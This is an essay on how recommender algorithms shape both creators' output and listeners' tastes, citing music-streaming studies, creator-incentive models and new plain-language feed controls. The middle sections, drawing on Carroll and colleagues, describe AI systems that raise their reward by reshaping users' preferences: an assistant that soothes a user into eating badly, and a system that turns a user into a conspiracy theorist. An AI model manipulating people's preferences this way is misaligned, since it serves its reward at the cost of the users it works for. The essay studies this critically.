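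A ranking system can favour a feature it wasn't designed to favour. *Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2025) cites reports that Spotify's recommender rewards songs that listeners finish and penalizes songs they abandon. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance each minute of stopping the music for a reason unrelated to the song, such as arriving at work. She will finish 81% of two-minute songs but only 66% of four-minute songs, even if she likes both equally. A system that treats finishing a song as a sign of liking it will therefore promote the shorter songs.

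Schnidman studied Spotify data from 2018 covering 180 million times a listener was given a song. He found that people were less likely to finish longer songs, but a song's length made almost no difference to whether they got past the opening. This is indirect evidence about the recommender, because he inferred what it favours from what listeners finished, not from records of what it recommended.

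Some of what social media algorithms reward is publicly known. Facebook's 2018 formula gave weight to comments and reshares, so a post that started an argument could outrank one that people quietly enjoyed. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned in 2018 that junk and divisive content was getting a boost. More recently, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported similar findings about X. However, hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, so it isn't obvious that ranking rewards anger itself.

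### When creators converge

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, model creators as players in a game. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user's taste *u* and an item *p* are lists of numbers, and the item's value to her is the product *u*ᵀ*p*. The recommender knows all these values and shows each user the item worth most to her. Each creator makes one item and earns one unit for every user who gets it, minus a production cost of

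‖*p*‖^β,

where ‖*p*‖ is the length of the list in the geometric sense and measures quality. The exponent β sets how steeply costs rise with quality.

Suppose a folk fan has taste (1, 0) and a techno fan has taste (0, 1). A folk song (1, 0) costs 1 to make and is worth 1 to the folk fan and nothing to the techno fan. A techno song (0, 1) also costs 1, but only the techno fan values it, at 1. A folk-techno blend (1, 1) is worth 1 to both listeners, but its vector has length √2, so it costs 2^(β/2).

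| β | Cost of one blend that pleases both | Cost of one folk song and one techno song |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

The blend costs less to make than two specialized songs that please both listeners equally when β is below 2, and more when β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that creators' behaviour changes at the same point. Up to β = 2, the game has an equilibrium (a state where no creator can gain by switching) in which everyone makes the half-and-half blend and competes only on quality. Above 2, creators always spread across genres, and any finite number of them will spread across infinitely many blends rather than simply dividing into folk and techno.

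The threshold depends on how similar the listeners are. For two equally large groups whose tastes are at an angle θ, it is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ).

The folk and techno fans' tastes are 90° apart, which gives a threshold of 2. If they were only 60° apart, the threshold would be 4. With β = 3, creators would specialize at 90° but could all converge on one blend at 60°. The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold, so adding creators wouldn't by itself bring back folk and techno.

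Creators in this game may all make the same kind of thing even though the recommender is perfectly personalized and isn't designed to change anyone's tastes. The model treats listeners' tastes as fixed. But if the two fans grew to like the blend because nobody offered them anything else, the angle between their tastes would shrink and, by the formula, the threshold would rise. Creators would then have even less reason to specialize.

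### How randomness changes what creators make

Hron and colleagues studied a similar game, but held quality constant and varied the recommender. In their model, the chance that a user sees creator *i*'s item is

exp(*m*ᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(*m*ⱼ/τ),

where *m*ᵢ is how well the item matches her taste and the sum covers all creators. The "temperature" τ sets how random the recommendations are. When τ is close to zero, she nearly always gets the best match. A higher τ can represent deliberate exploration.

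Suppose 100 folk fans and 100 techno fans get one recommendation each. Ten creators make the half-and-half blend, which scores 0.71 with every fan because every item now has length 1. Each creator gets 20 recommendations. One creator considers switching to pure folk, which scores 1 with folk fans and 0 with techno fans.

| Temperature | Audience if she keeps making the blend | Audience if she switches to folk |
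|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (little randomness) | 20 | 68 |
| 1 (a lot of randomness) | 20 | 18 |

With little randomness, the algorithm reliably matches her with folk fans, so specializing in folk more than triples her audience. With a lot of randomness, she would gain only three folk fans by switching and lose five techno fans, so she does better by making the blend.

Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature is high enough, creators can gain almost nothing by departing from the average user's taste. When they computed what creators would make for users modelled on MovieLens and Last.fm data, the content was similar at a temperature of 1 and more varied at lower temperatures. When the recommender described each MovieLens user with 50 numbers instead of 3, creators had an incentive to make content that catered more to men, who were 71% of the users.

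The result complicates Knight's advice that services should explore more. If musicians respond to the algorithm, exploration may leave less unfamiliar music to explore. Whether this outweighs the benefits he describes probably depends on how quickly musicians adapt, which can't be determined from either model.

Hron and colleagues also assume that creators know everyone's tastes and can choose exactly how the system will represent their work. They defend this as a rough approximation for successful YouTubers, who have detailed statistics and a strong financial reason to experiment. The assumption is much less plausible for casual users who post holiday videos.

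### Attention as payment

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that considers how creators will react when it chooses its algorithm. The platform earns money from advertisements, and creators work harder if they expect a bigger audience. The quality of a creator's work is their ability multiplied by their effort.

Suppose a creator will put in up to √*X*/10 units of effort for an audience of *X* viewers. Each viewer values the time it takes to watch a video at 1, and a video of quality 1 is also worth 1 to her. If a creator of ability 1 gets 25 viewers, the video's quality is 0.5, and it isn't worth their time. With 100 viewers the quality is 1, and with 400 it is 2. So the platform should give this creator either a large audience or none. Chen, Li and Preuss call the result an "attention cliff," where creators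 just below some level of ability get no attention and those just above it get a substantial amount.

The cliff affects niche subjects most. If only 50 people care about bookbinding, the creator in the example can't reach a quality of 1 by serving them, although someone of ability 1.5 could. In the full model, whole categories can disappear because the audience is too small to motivate anyone good enough. Among the creators who remain, those of somewhat different ability tend to get similar audiences and make work of similar quality, with the more able ones putting in less effort.

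The best algorithm for the platform also shows some people videos that aren't worth their time, because the larger audience encourages the creator to make better videos for everyone else. This complicates the test that Freitas-Groff's commenter proposed, which looks for an algorithm that gives up immediate clicks. An algorithm could give up clicks now to motivate creators and get more clicks later without changing any viewer's tastes, so a real platform that did this wouldn't necessarily be trying to change its users.

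### Shorter songs and earlier voices

Some of the clearest measurements of changing supply come from popular music. In *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, Léveillé Gauvin (2018) analysed 303 American top-10 singles from 1986 to 2015. He measured tempo, the number of words in the title, how self-focused the lyrics were, and how long the singer took to come in and to mention the title. Overall, the songs changed in ways that should grab attention sooner. The largest change was in introductions. According to The Lantern, Ohio State University's student newspaper, the average introduction shrank from about 22 seconds in the mid-1980s to 5 seconds by 2015.

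Most of that period came before Spotify entered the American market in 2011. Léveillé Gauvin doesn't attribute the whole change to streaming. In *Has music streaming killed the instrumental intro?* (2017), a press release about the work, he pointed out that CDs had already made skipping far easier than it was on vinyl or cassette.

Songs have also become shorter. A University of Hamburg team (2022) found that song lengths had fallen in almost all genres over ten years. Schnidman used songs from 1940 to 2022 to estimate how the average length of Billboard Hot 100 songs changed as each new technology arrived.

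| Technology | Associated change in average length |
|---|---|
| Cassette | +49 seconds |
| CD | +53 seconds |
| Digital sales | −21 seconds |
| Streaming (from 2011) | −12 seconds |
| Spotify's recommender (from 2015) | −24 seconds |

So songs were already getting shorter when people bought downloads, before streaming took over. The method can't show that recommendation matters more than streaming itself, as the last row seems to suggest, because its estimate of the recommender's effect includes the effects of any other lasting change after 2015. One such change is the rise of TikTok, where a few seconds of a song can make it a hit.

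### Payment or recommendation?

Spotify's payment rule would favour short songs even if the service recommended nothing. Spotify counts a play once it lasts more than 30 seconds, and divides most of the money among rights holders according to their share of these plays. An hour of listening contains 20 three-minute songs but 15 four-minute songs, so the shorter songs get a third more plays. Morris (2019) notes that a two-minute song earns as much as an eight-minute one, and reports that the average song on Drake's 2018 album was 11% shorter than on his 2016 album.

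The rule also gives musicians a reason to bring in the voice or the chorus early, since a listener who skips after 20 seconds earns them nothing. A recommender that rewards songs that listeners finish encourages the same two changes. Streaming's share of the industry's revenue grew through the 2010s, so the payment incentive became stronger as recommendation spread.

One way to separate the two is to change the recommender while keeping the payment rule, as Schnidman did in a model of the industry. He estimated that a song in Spotify's American top 200 typically costs about $170,000 to make and release, then calculated which of 1,053 songs from 2018 would still have covered their costs if Spotify had recommended music at random. In the model, 274 would have lost money. These songs averaged 184 seconds, compared with 217 for the rest.

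Without the recommender, some of the 1,053 songs in Schnidman's model would be unprofitable, and removing them would raise the average length by only about 9 seconds, from about 208. Schnidman says songs would be 33 seconds longer, but that is the difference in average length between the songs that would survive and those that would disappear. The true effect could be larger, because labels in the model can only decide whether to release a song, whereas real musicians can also cut its introduction. It could also be smaller, because the estimate depends on Schnidman's inference about what the recommender favours.

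In the model, listeners would be about 4% worse off overall with random recommendations, partly because labels would release fewer songs.

### Do creators respond?

People in the music business believe they respond to streaming. In The Economist's *The economics of streaming is changing pop songs*, the music publisher Justin Kalifowitz says long introductions are a thing of the past. The article's example is U2's "Where the Streets Have No Name", whose first words come after nearly two minutes. Schnidman also reports that music executives have confirmed changing what they release to suit the recommender.

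But creators don't always act on their beliefs about an algorithm. In *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, Shim and Jhaver (2026) asked 584 content creators how they would handle a hateful comment. The creators thought the recommendation algorithm would reward replying most. This belief didn't predict which response they said they would choose, but their concerns about emotional safety and public image did. A decision about a hateful comment may be unusually personal, so creators may still choose topics and titles they think the algorithm rewards.

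Experiments give better evidence of cause. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day experiment with a very large video platform in January 2021. The platform's managers selected a random 15% of its most popular creators. The recommender stopped showing these creators' videos to 10% of users, while another 10% served as a control group. This reduced the average popularity of the creators the first group saw by about a quarter.

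Those users watched 1.34% less video but uploaded 2.71% more. Zeng and colleagues think that seeing fewer stars made the competition look less daunting. Some may also have made more videos because they spent less time watching.

This is strong evidence that a recommender can change how much people create, but we can infer little from it about the second link. The experiment changed what people saw, not how the platform ranked their own videos, and their own popularity stayed the same, so they weren't learning which features the algorithm rewards. Zeng and colleagues also measured how many videos people uploaded, not what kind.

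Other research comes closer to showing that creators respond to reward. Chen, Li and Preuss cite a 2024 study of Reddit by Srinivasan, which found that anonymous users' posting responds strongly to attention, even where they have little prospect of money or reputation. A change of algorithm can also serve as a natural experiment. According to reports cited by Hron and colleagues, Facebook's 2018 change led to more negative political messaging in Poland. If so, political messages changed in content as well as number. But comparing Poland before and after the change can't rule out other causes, such as a bitter election campaign.

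To test whether rankings influence what creators make, a platform could randomly boost either the cooking or the travel videos of each creator who posts both. If those with boosted cooking videos then made more of them, the extra attention would be the cause. The platform could also check whether creators copied smaller features of the successful videos, such as a faster opening.

### The supply that both groups share

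In the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that research on feeds has focused too much on what users believe and too little on what they post. Ranking rewards some messages, so people learn what to post, and this gradually changes the information available to everyone. On this view, ranking can seriously damage the supply of information even when experiments find little short-term persuasion.

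Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds can't detect this damage, because both groups draw on the same posts. Suppose that 20% of a network's political posts would be angry if it had always shown posts in chronological order. After years of ranking, people have learned to post more angrily, so the figure is now 30%, and the algorithm raises it to 40% in people's feeds. Researchers then switch half of the users to a chronological feed. That half sees 30% angry posts and the other half sees 40%, so the measured effect on exposure is 10 percentage points. But if the network had never ranked posts, everyone would have seen 20%, so the full effect is 20 points.

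Neither Meta's 2020 experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X could show people the posts that others would have written if ranking had never existed. Removing the accounts that people found through the algorithm wouldn't solve this problem.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that these experiments would miss an effect on supply, not that the effect is large. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A ranking that rewarded posts valued by both parties might lead people to write more of them, and an experiment on individual users would then underestimate the benefit.

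Hron and colleagues explain why platforms struggle to use A/B tests to measure how ranking affects what creators make. A company can't easily put creators into separate groups without limiting who sees their work, and creators may take a long time to adapt. A better experiment would change the ranking for a whole country or language community, where people mostly read one another's posts, and compare their posts over the next year with those from similar places. The estimate would probably be imprecise, though, because there are only a few countries to compare.

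### Did listeners come to prefer shorter songs?

The mere-exposure effect gives some reason to expect listeners' tastes to follow what musicians release. But people may also play shorter songs just because musicians release fewer long ones. Schnidman tested whether listeners' preferred song length had changed, using streams of songs in Spotify's American top 200 from 2017 to 2021.

If the growing supply of short songs had given people a taste for them, longer songs should have lost streams relative to shorter ones. Instead, longer songs gained about 3% over the five years. A second analysis, in which listeners choose among the 50 most popular songs of the week, also found a shift towards longer songs. Schnidman considers both changes too small to matter and concludes that listeners' preferences weren't driving the trend towards shorter songs.

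This is some evidence against the third link, but it isn't strong. Streams measure consumption rather than preference, and the data include only songs that were already hits. Tastes may also have changed before 2017, since much of the shortening had happened by then. And as long songs become rarer, each faces less competition for the listeners who still want one, so a long song could gain streams even while fewer people preferred long songs.

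Léveillé Gauvin's second study suggests the same. He paired 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular songs by the same artists, and found no evidence that the popular ones were better at grabbing attention. If audiences had developed a strong taste for early vocals and short titles, we might expect songs with those features to do better. But by 2015 the average introduction to a hit lasted only 5 seconds. If the less popular songs had equally short introductions, listeners had little difference to respond to.

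To test this directly, researchers could edit unfamiliar songs into two versions that differ only in whether the introduction lasts 5 or 20 seconds, and randomly assign listeners to rate one version of each song. They would repeat this with new listeners every year, in countries where streaming became popular at different times. If the preference for short introductions grew first where musicians had first shortened them, and only after they did so, that would be good evidence that taste had followed supply. It wouldn't show whether the recommender or the payment rule had changed the supply.

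## Which changes in preference are harmful, and compared with what?

Editors, teachers and friends all change people's tastes, so a recommender that does the same hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Suppose Lena's service began recommending jazz because it had licensed a jazz catalogue with very low royalties. Six months later she loves jazz, the rating test shows that the playlist changed her taste, and the service spends less on each hour she listens. Whether the service has harmed her depends on what we compare her present situation with.

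### Three baselines

Lena's earlier preferences are the easiest baseline to use, because a company can record them. By that standard, her move from guitar bands to jazz is a loss, but so was her earlier move to guitar bands, since at twelve she liked only chart pop. Earlier preferences can also be worth changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those patterns.

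A second baseline is the taste Lena would have had without the system. This baseline allows for the changes that come with growing up, and it resembles one of the "safe" paths that the 2022 simulations used to measure suspicious shifts. But life without the system may be worse. Perhaps Lena would have spent those six months hearing only the same forty songs on the radio at work and lost interest in everything else. Compared with that baseline, a service that kept her curious would count as the distorting influence. "Without the system" could also mean no recommendations, a list of hits or an editor's playlist, as in the experiments on variety, and each might have left her with different tastes.

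The third option is to tell Lena everything, including the royalties, and ask whether she is glad of the change. The playlist has shaped the preferences she would use to answer, so a yes is hard to rely on, even though it seems patronizing to insist that she was harmed if she is glad. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and sincerely approves, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

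Some philosophers would instead ask an idealized Alice who is calm, impartial and fully informed. This Alice is hypothetical, so someone else has to guess what she would say.

### When the reward itself can change

Carroll and colleagues, who again include Russell, model the problem formally. In the standard model behind reinforcement learning, a system in state *s* takes an action *a*, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function *R*. Their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's "cognitive state" θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's action can change θ as well as *s*.

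The same recommendation can now be good according to one θ and bad according to another. If no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which θ to judge by.

Lena's case is ambiguous in this sense. Suppose that each month the service gives her either her usual mix or jazz, and that one month of jazz makes her a jazz lover for good. Without it, her taste would have stayed the same. Guitar-loving Lena values a month of the usual mix at 1 and a month of jazz at −2. Jazz-loving Lena values them at 0 and 3. Over ten months the totals are:

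| Who evaluates | Usual mix throughout | Jazz throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar-loving Lena | 10 | −20 |
| Jazz-loving Lena | 0 | 30 |
| Lena as she is each month | 10 | 25 |

A long-horizon recommender maximizes the last row if her clicks reflect her current taste. As with Omar's chess videos, later gains outweigh an early loss, here by the third month. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system that turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist also comes out ahead at the third step. They prove a general version for simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change. If the changed person yields a higher average reward in the long run, a system that maximizes reward as the person experiences it and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change them.

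They then compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize. The table shows how each applies to Lena, with the usual mix as "inaction", meaning what happens if the system does nothing.

| Notion | How it judges a plan | Choice for Lena | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her taste at each moment | Jazz | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | By her taste at the end | Jazz | Ignores all her earlier objections |
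| Initial reward | By her taste at the start | Usual mix | Can lock in her first taste |
| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had under inaction | Usual mix | Gives up on improving those tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste at each moment, but her tastes must develop as they would under inaction | Usual mix | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic reward | By the next step only | Usual mix | Still allows influence that pays at once |
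| Privileged reward | By one taste the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose the correct taste |
| ParetoUD | No possible Lena may be worse off than under inaction | Usual mix | May forbid everything except inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. It would favour jazz for Lena even if the plan lasted a single month, because she would end the month as a jazz lover and rate it 3, whereas with her usual mix she would remain a guitar fan and rate it 1.

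Judging everything by a user's initial preferences fails in two ways, although it looks safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, and later recovered by chance, the system would steer him back toward conspiracy theories. It can also move people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system serving that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, miserable. The natural shifts notion has the same problem, since he would have kept the ambition anyway, and so does privileged reward if the designer treats the ambition as correct.

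Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so optimizing over a short horizon rewards its use, while a longer horizon may discourage it.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most careful of the eight. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

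where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ evaluates it. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy beats for one version of the person without being worse for another. For Lena, only the usual mix passes, because a single month of jazz takes guitar-loving Lena below 10. If she had been indifferent at the start, valuing jazz at 1 as well, jazz would pass easily, with 10 against 10 by her old taste and 30 against 0 by her new one. ParetoUD therefore permits the influence that nobody could object to, but it would also stop most people from ever acquiring a taste for anything they dislike at first.

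Now suppose a friend with wonderful taste made the playlist for Lena's sake. The numbers stay the same, so a rule that uses only those numbers must either allow both the friend and the service or stop both. Carroll and colleagues make this point by retelling their own example, and in some versions the same influence looks desirable.

Carroll and colleagues constructed their cases, and each shows only that a notion of alignment can fail. A rule that would ruin a reluctant poet's life might still work well enough for choosing songs. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each one changes. No company knows this, but the difficulty would remain even if one did. The researchers take some comfort from the fact that people regularly help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

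### Manipulation by something without intentions

The service differs from the friend mostly in why it chose jazz and whether it told her. Accounts of manipulation are meant to capture this kind of difference. At least one definition discussed in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* requires that the person's response benefit the system, and here it does, by lowering the royalties the service pays.

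Many accounts also require intent. A ranking formula has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) discusses a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The simulated agent that showed left-wing users right-wing posts to get more clicks later would probably qualify. A myopic recommender that gives cheap tracks a small bonus wouldn't, however much it changed Lena's taste. Intent could then lie with the people around the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or on effects that someone could have foreseen, as the law does with negligence. Lena's service meant to save money and probably didn't mean to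 change her taste, but it could have foreseen that six months of jazz might do so.

According to Franklin and colleagues, the most influential view defines manipulation as hidden influence. By this definition, an algorithm can manipulate Lena without intending anything, since she can be unaware of the royalties even if nothing is trying to hide them from her. But manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, since a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is happening. Concealment alone doesn't make influence harmful either, since a friend might slip good records into a playlist without saying so.

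A third group of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, which an optimizer can easily do without intending to. This standard is far too broad for taste, because people don't reason their way into enjoying a saxophone solo. The mere-exposure effect gives the listener no reason to like the music, whether the repetition comes from a recommender or a parent's record collection. The standard fits better when people act against what they want. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes users who stay on a platform when they would rather leave. At first they may only miss an evening's laundry, but over time they may lose years to scrolling.

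So an optimizer can meet the concealment and reasoning accounts without having any intentions. It meets the intent account only if planning counts as intent, or if the intentions of the people who built it are enough.

### Lena pressed play

Arguably, nothing bad happened. Lena could have skipped every jazz track or searched for guitar bands, and she now enjoys a kind of music she used to be indifferent to. If anyone lost out, it may have been the musicians on low royalties or the guitar bands she plays less. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be beneficial, and point out that it may be the main reason to build a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

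Tsiappourdhi (2026), writing for a marketing agency in *User-controlled algorithms*, argues more strongly that users are responsible for their feeds. He says users have always controlled their feeds through what they finish, rewatch or linger on, and that these signals reflect what users want more accurately than a menu of preferences does.

Behaviour is often a poor guide to what someone wants. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer who worked on the company's recommendations describes playing music to fall asleep. Every week the service recommended sleepy piano and atmospheric synths, and rarely the funk, dance music and West African tracks the engineer played by day. The engineer did want to hear the sleep music, but this was evidence of a need for sleep. A user who is responsible for choosing what to play isn't necessarily responsible for what a company infers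 from that choice.

Lena's new taste seems harmless in itself. She would have a stronger complaint if the jazz had displaced music she would have enjoyed more, or if she now wished she listened less. She might also fairly object that the service recommended jazz to save money but presented the choice as a judgment about her taste. That objection would apply even if she had hated the jazz.

### Telling the algorithm in words

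By late 2026 several large platforms let users state their interests in ordinary language. In a post that the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said language models had made this possible because they can now describe in words the clusters of similar items that ranking systems store only as numbers.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a summary of the topics behind each user's Reels, which users could edit by typing what they wanted more or less of. By June 2026 the summary covered the whole app. An Engadget reporter who asked for fewer ads got an error message (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*). Facebook added a similar control in October and, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026), also began asking follow-up questions when users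 marked a post as interesting or not.

Threads users could adjust their feed for three days by writing a public post beginning "Dear Algo", as Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains. A private version followed in June, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*.

Lena could use the tool described in Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* to see the service's profile of her taste and make corrections that affect her homepage. Spotify first offered the tool to Premium subscribers in New Zealand and had extended it to eligible Premium listeners more widely by September, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026).

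YouTube instead let viewers create separate feeds from written prompts. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reports that signed-in American viewers using English could keep three feeds, or eight with Premium, but only if their watch history was on. A prompt expires after 30 days without use. According to YouTube's help page, videos watched in a custom feed may influence the main Home recommendations. Someone who asks for short meditations after work could therefore end up like the Spotify engineer, with a request made for one purpose treated as evidence of their general taste.

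### When the request and the behaviour disagree

Suppose a listener types "less jazz" on Monday and then plays jazz every evening until Friday. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks whether a recommender should follow the request or the later behaviour. His example, from news recommenders, is someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results, and whose feed keeps showing stories about it after the good news. Meta says that it combines written instructions with its existing signals, and TikTok says that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. A user therefore can't tell when later behaviour will outweigh a request.

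This is again the problem of choosing a baseline. A service that always follows Monday's request holds Lena to an earlier preference, as the initial-reward notion does, even if she has really changed her mind. But if the service always follows behaviour instead, the request is useless to anyone who made it because they don't trust their own evening habits, like Alice with her junk food.

Trattner proposes letting the user settle it in advance. If she pauses a subject for a month, the pause should last the month unless she deliberately cancels it, whatever she clicks on, while a vaguer "show less" could adapt to her behaviour. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to explain what will replace it. This seems a sensible compromise, since an expiry date limits how long an old preference can bind her. But it doesn't address the service's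 influence on the request itself. If Lena types "more jazz" after six months of cheap jazz, the control will act on a preference that the service created.

European law gives users only limited control over recommendations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, and requires the largest platforms to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* criticizes most of those platforms for making this option hard to reach or not preserving the user's choice. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary. Trattner suggests that auditors check whether an excluded topic returns early, and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a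 suitable baseline.
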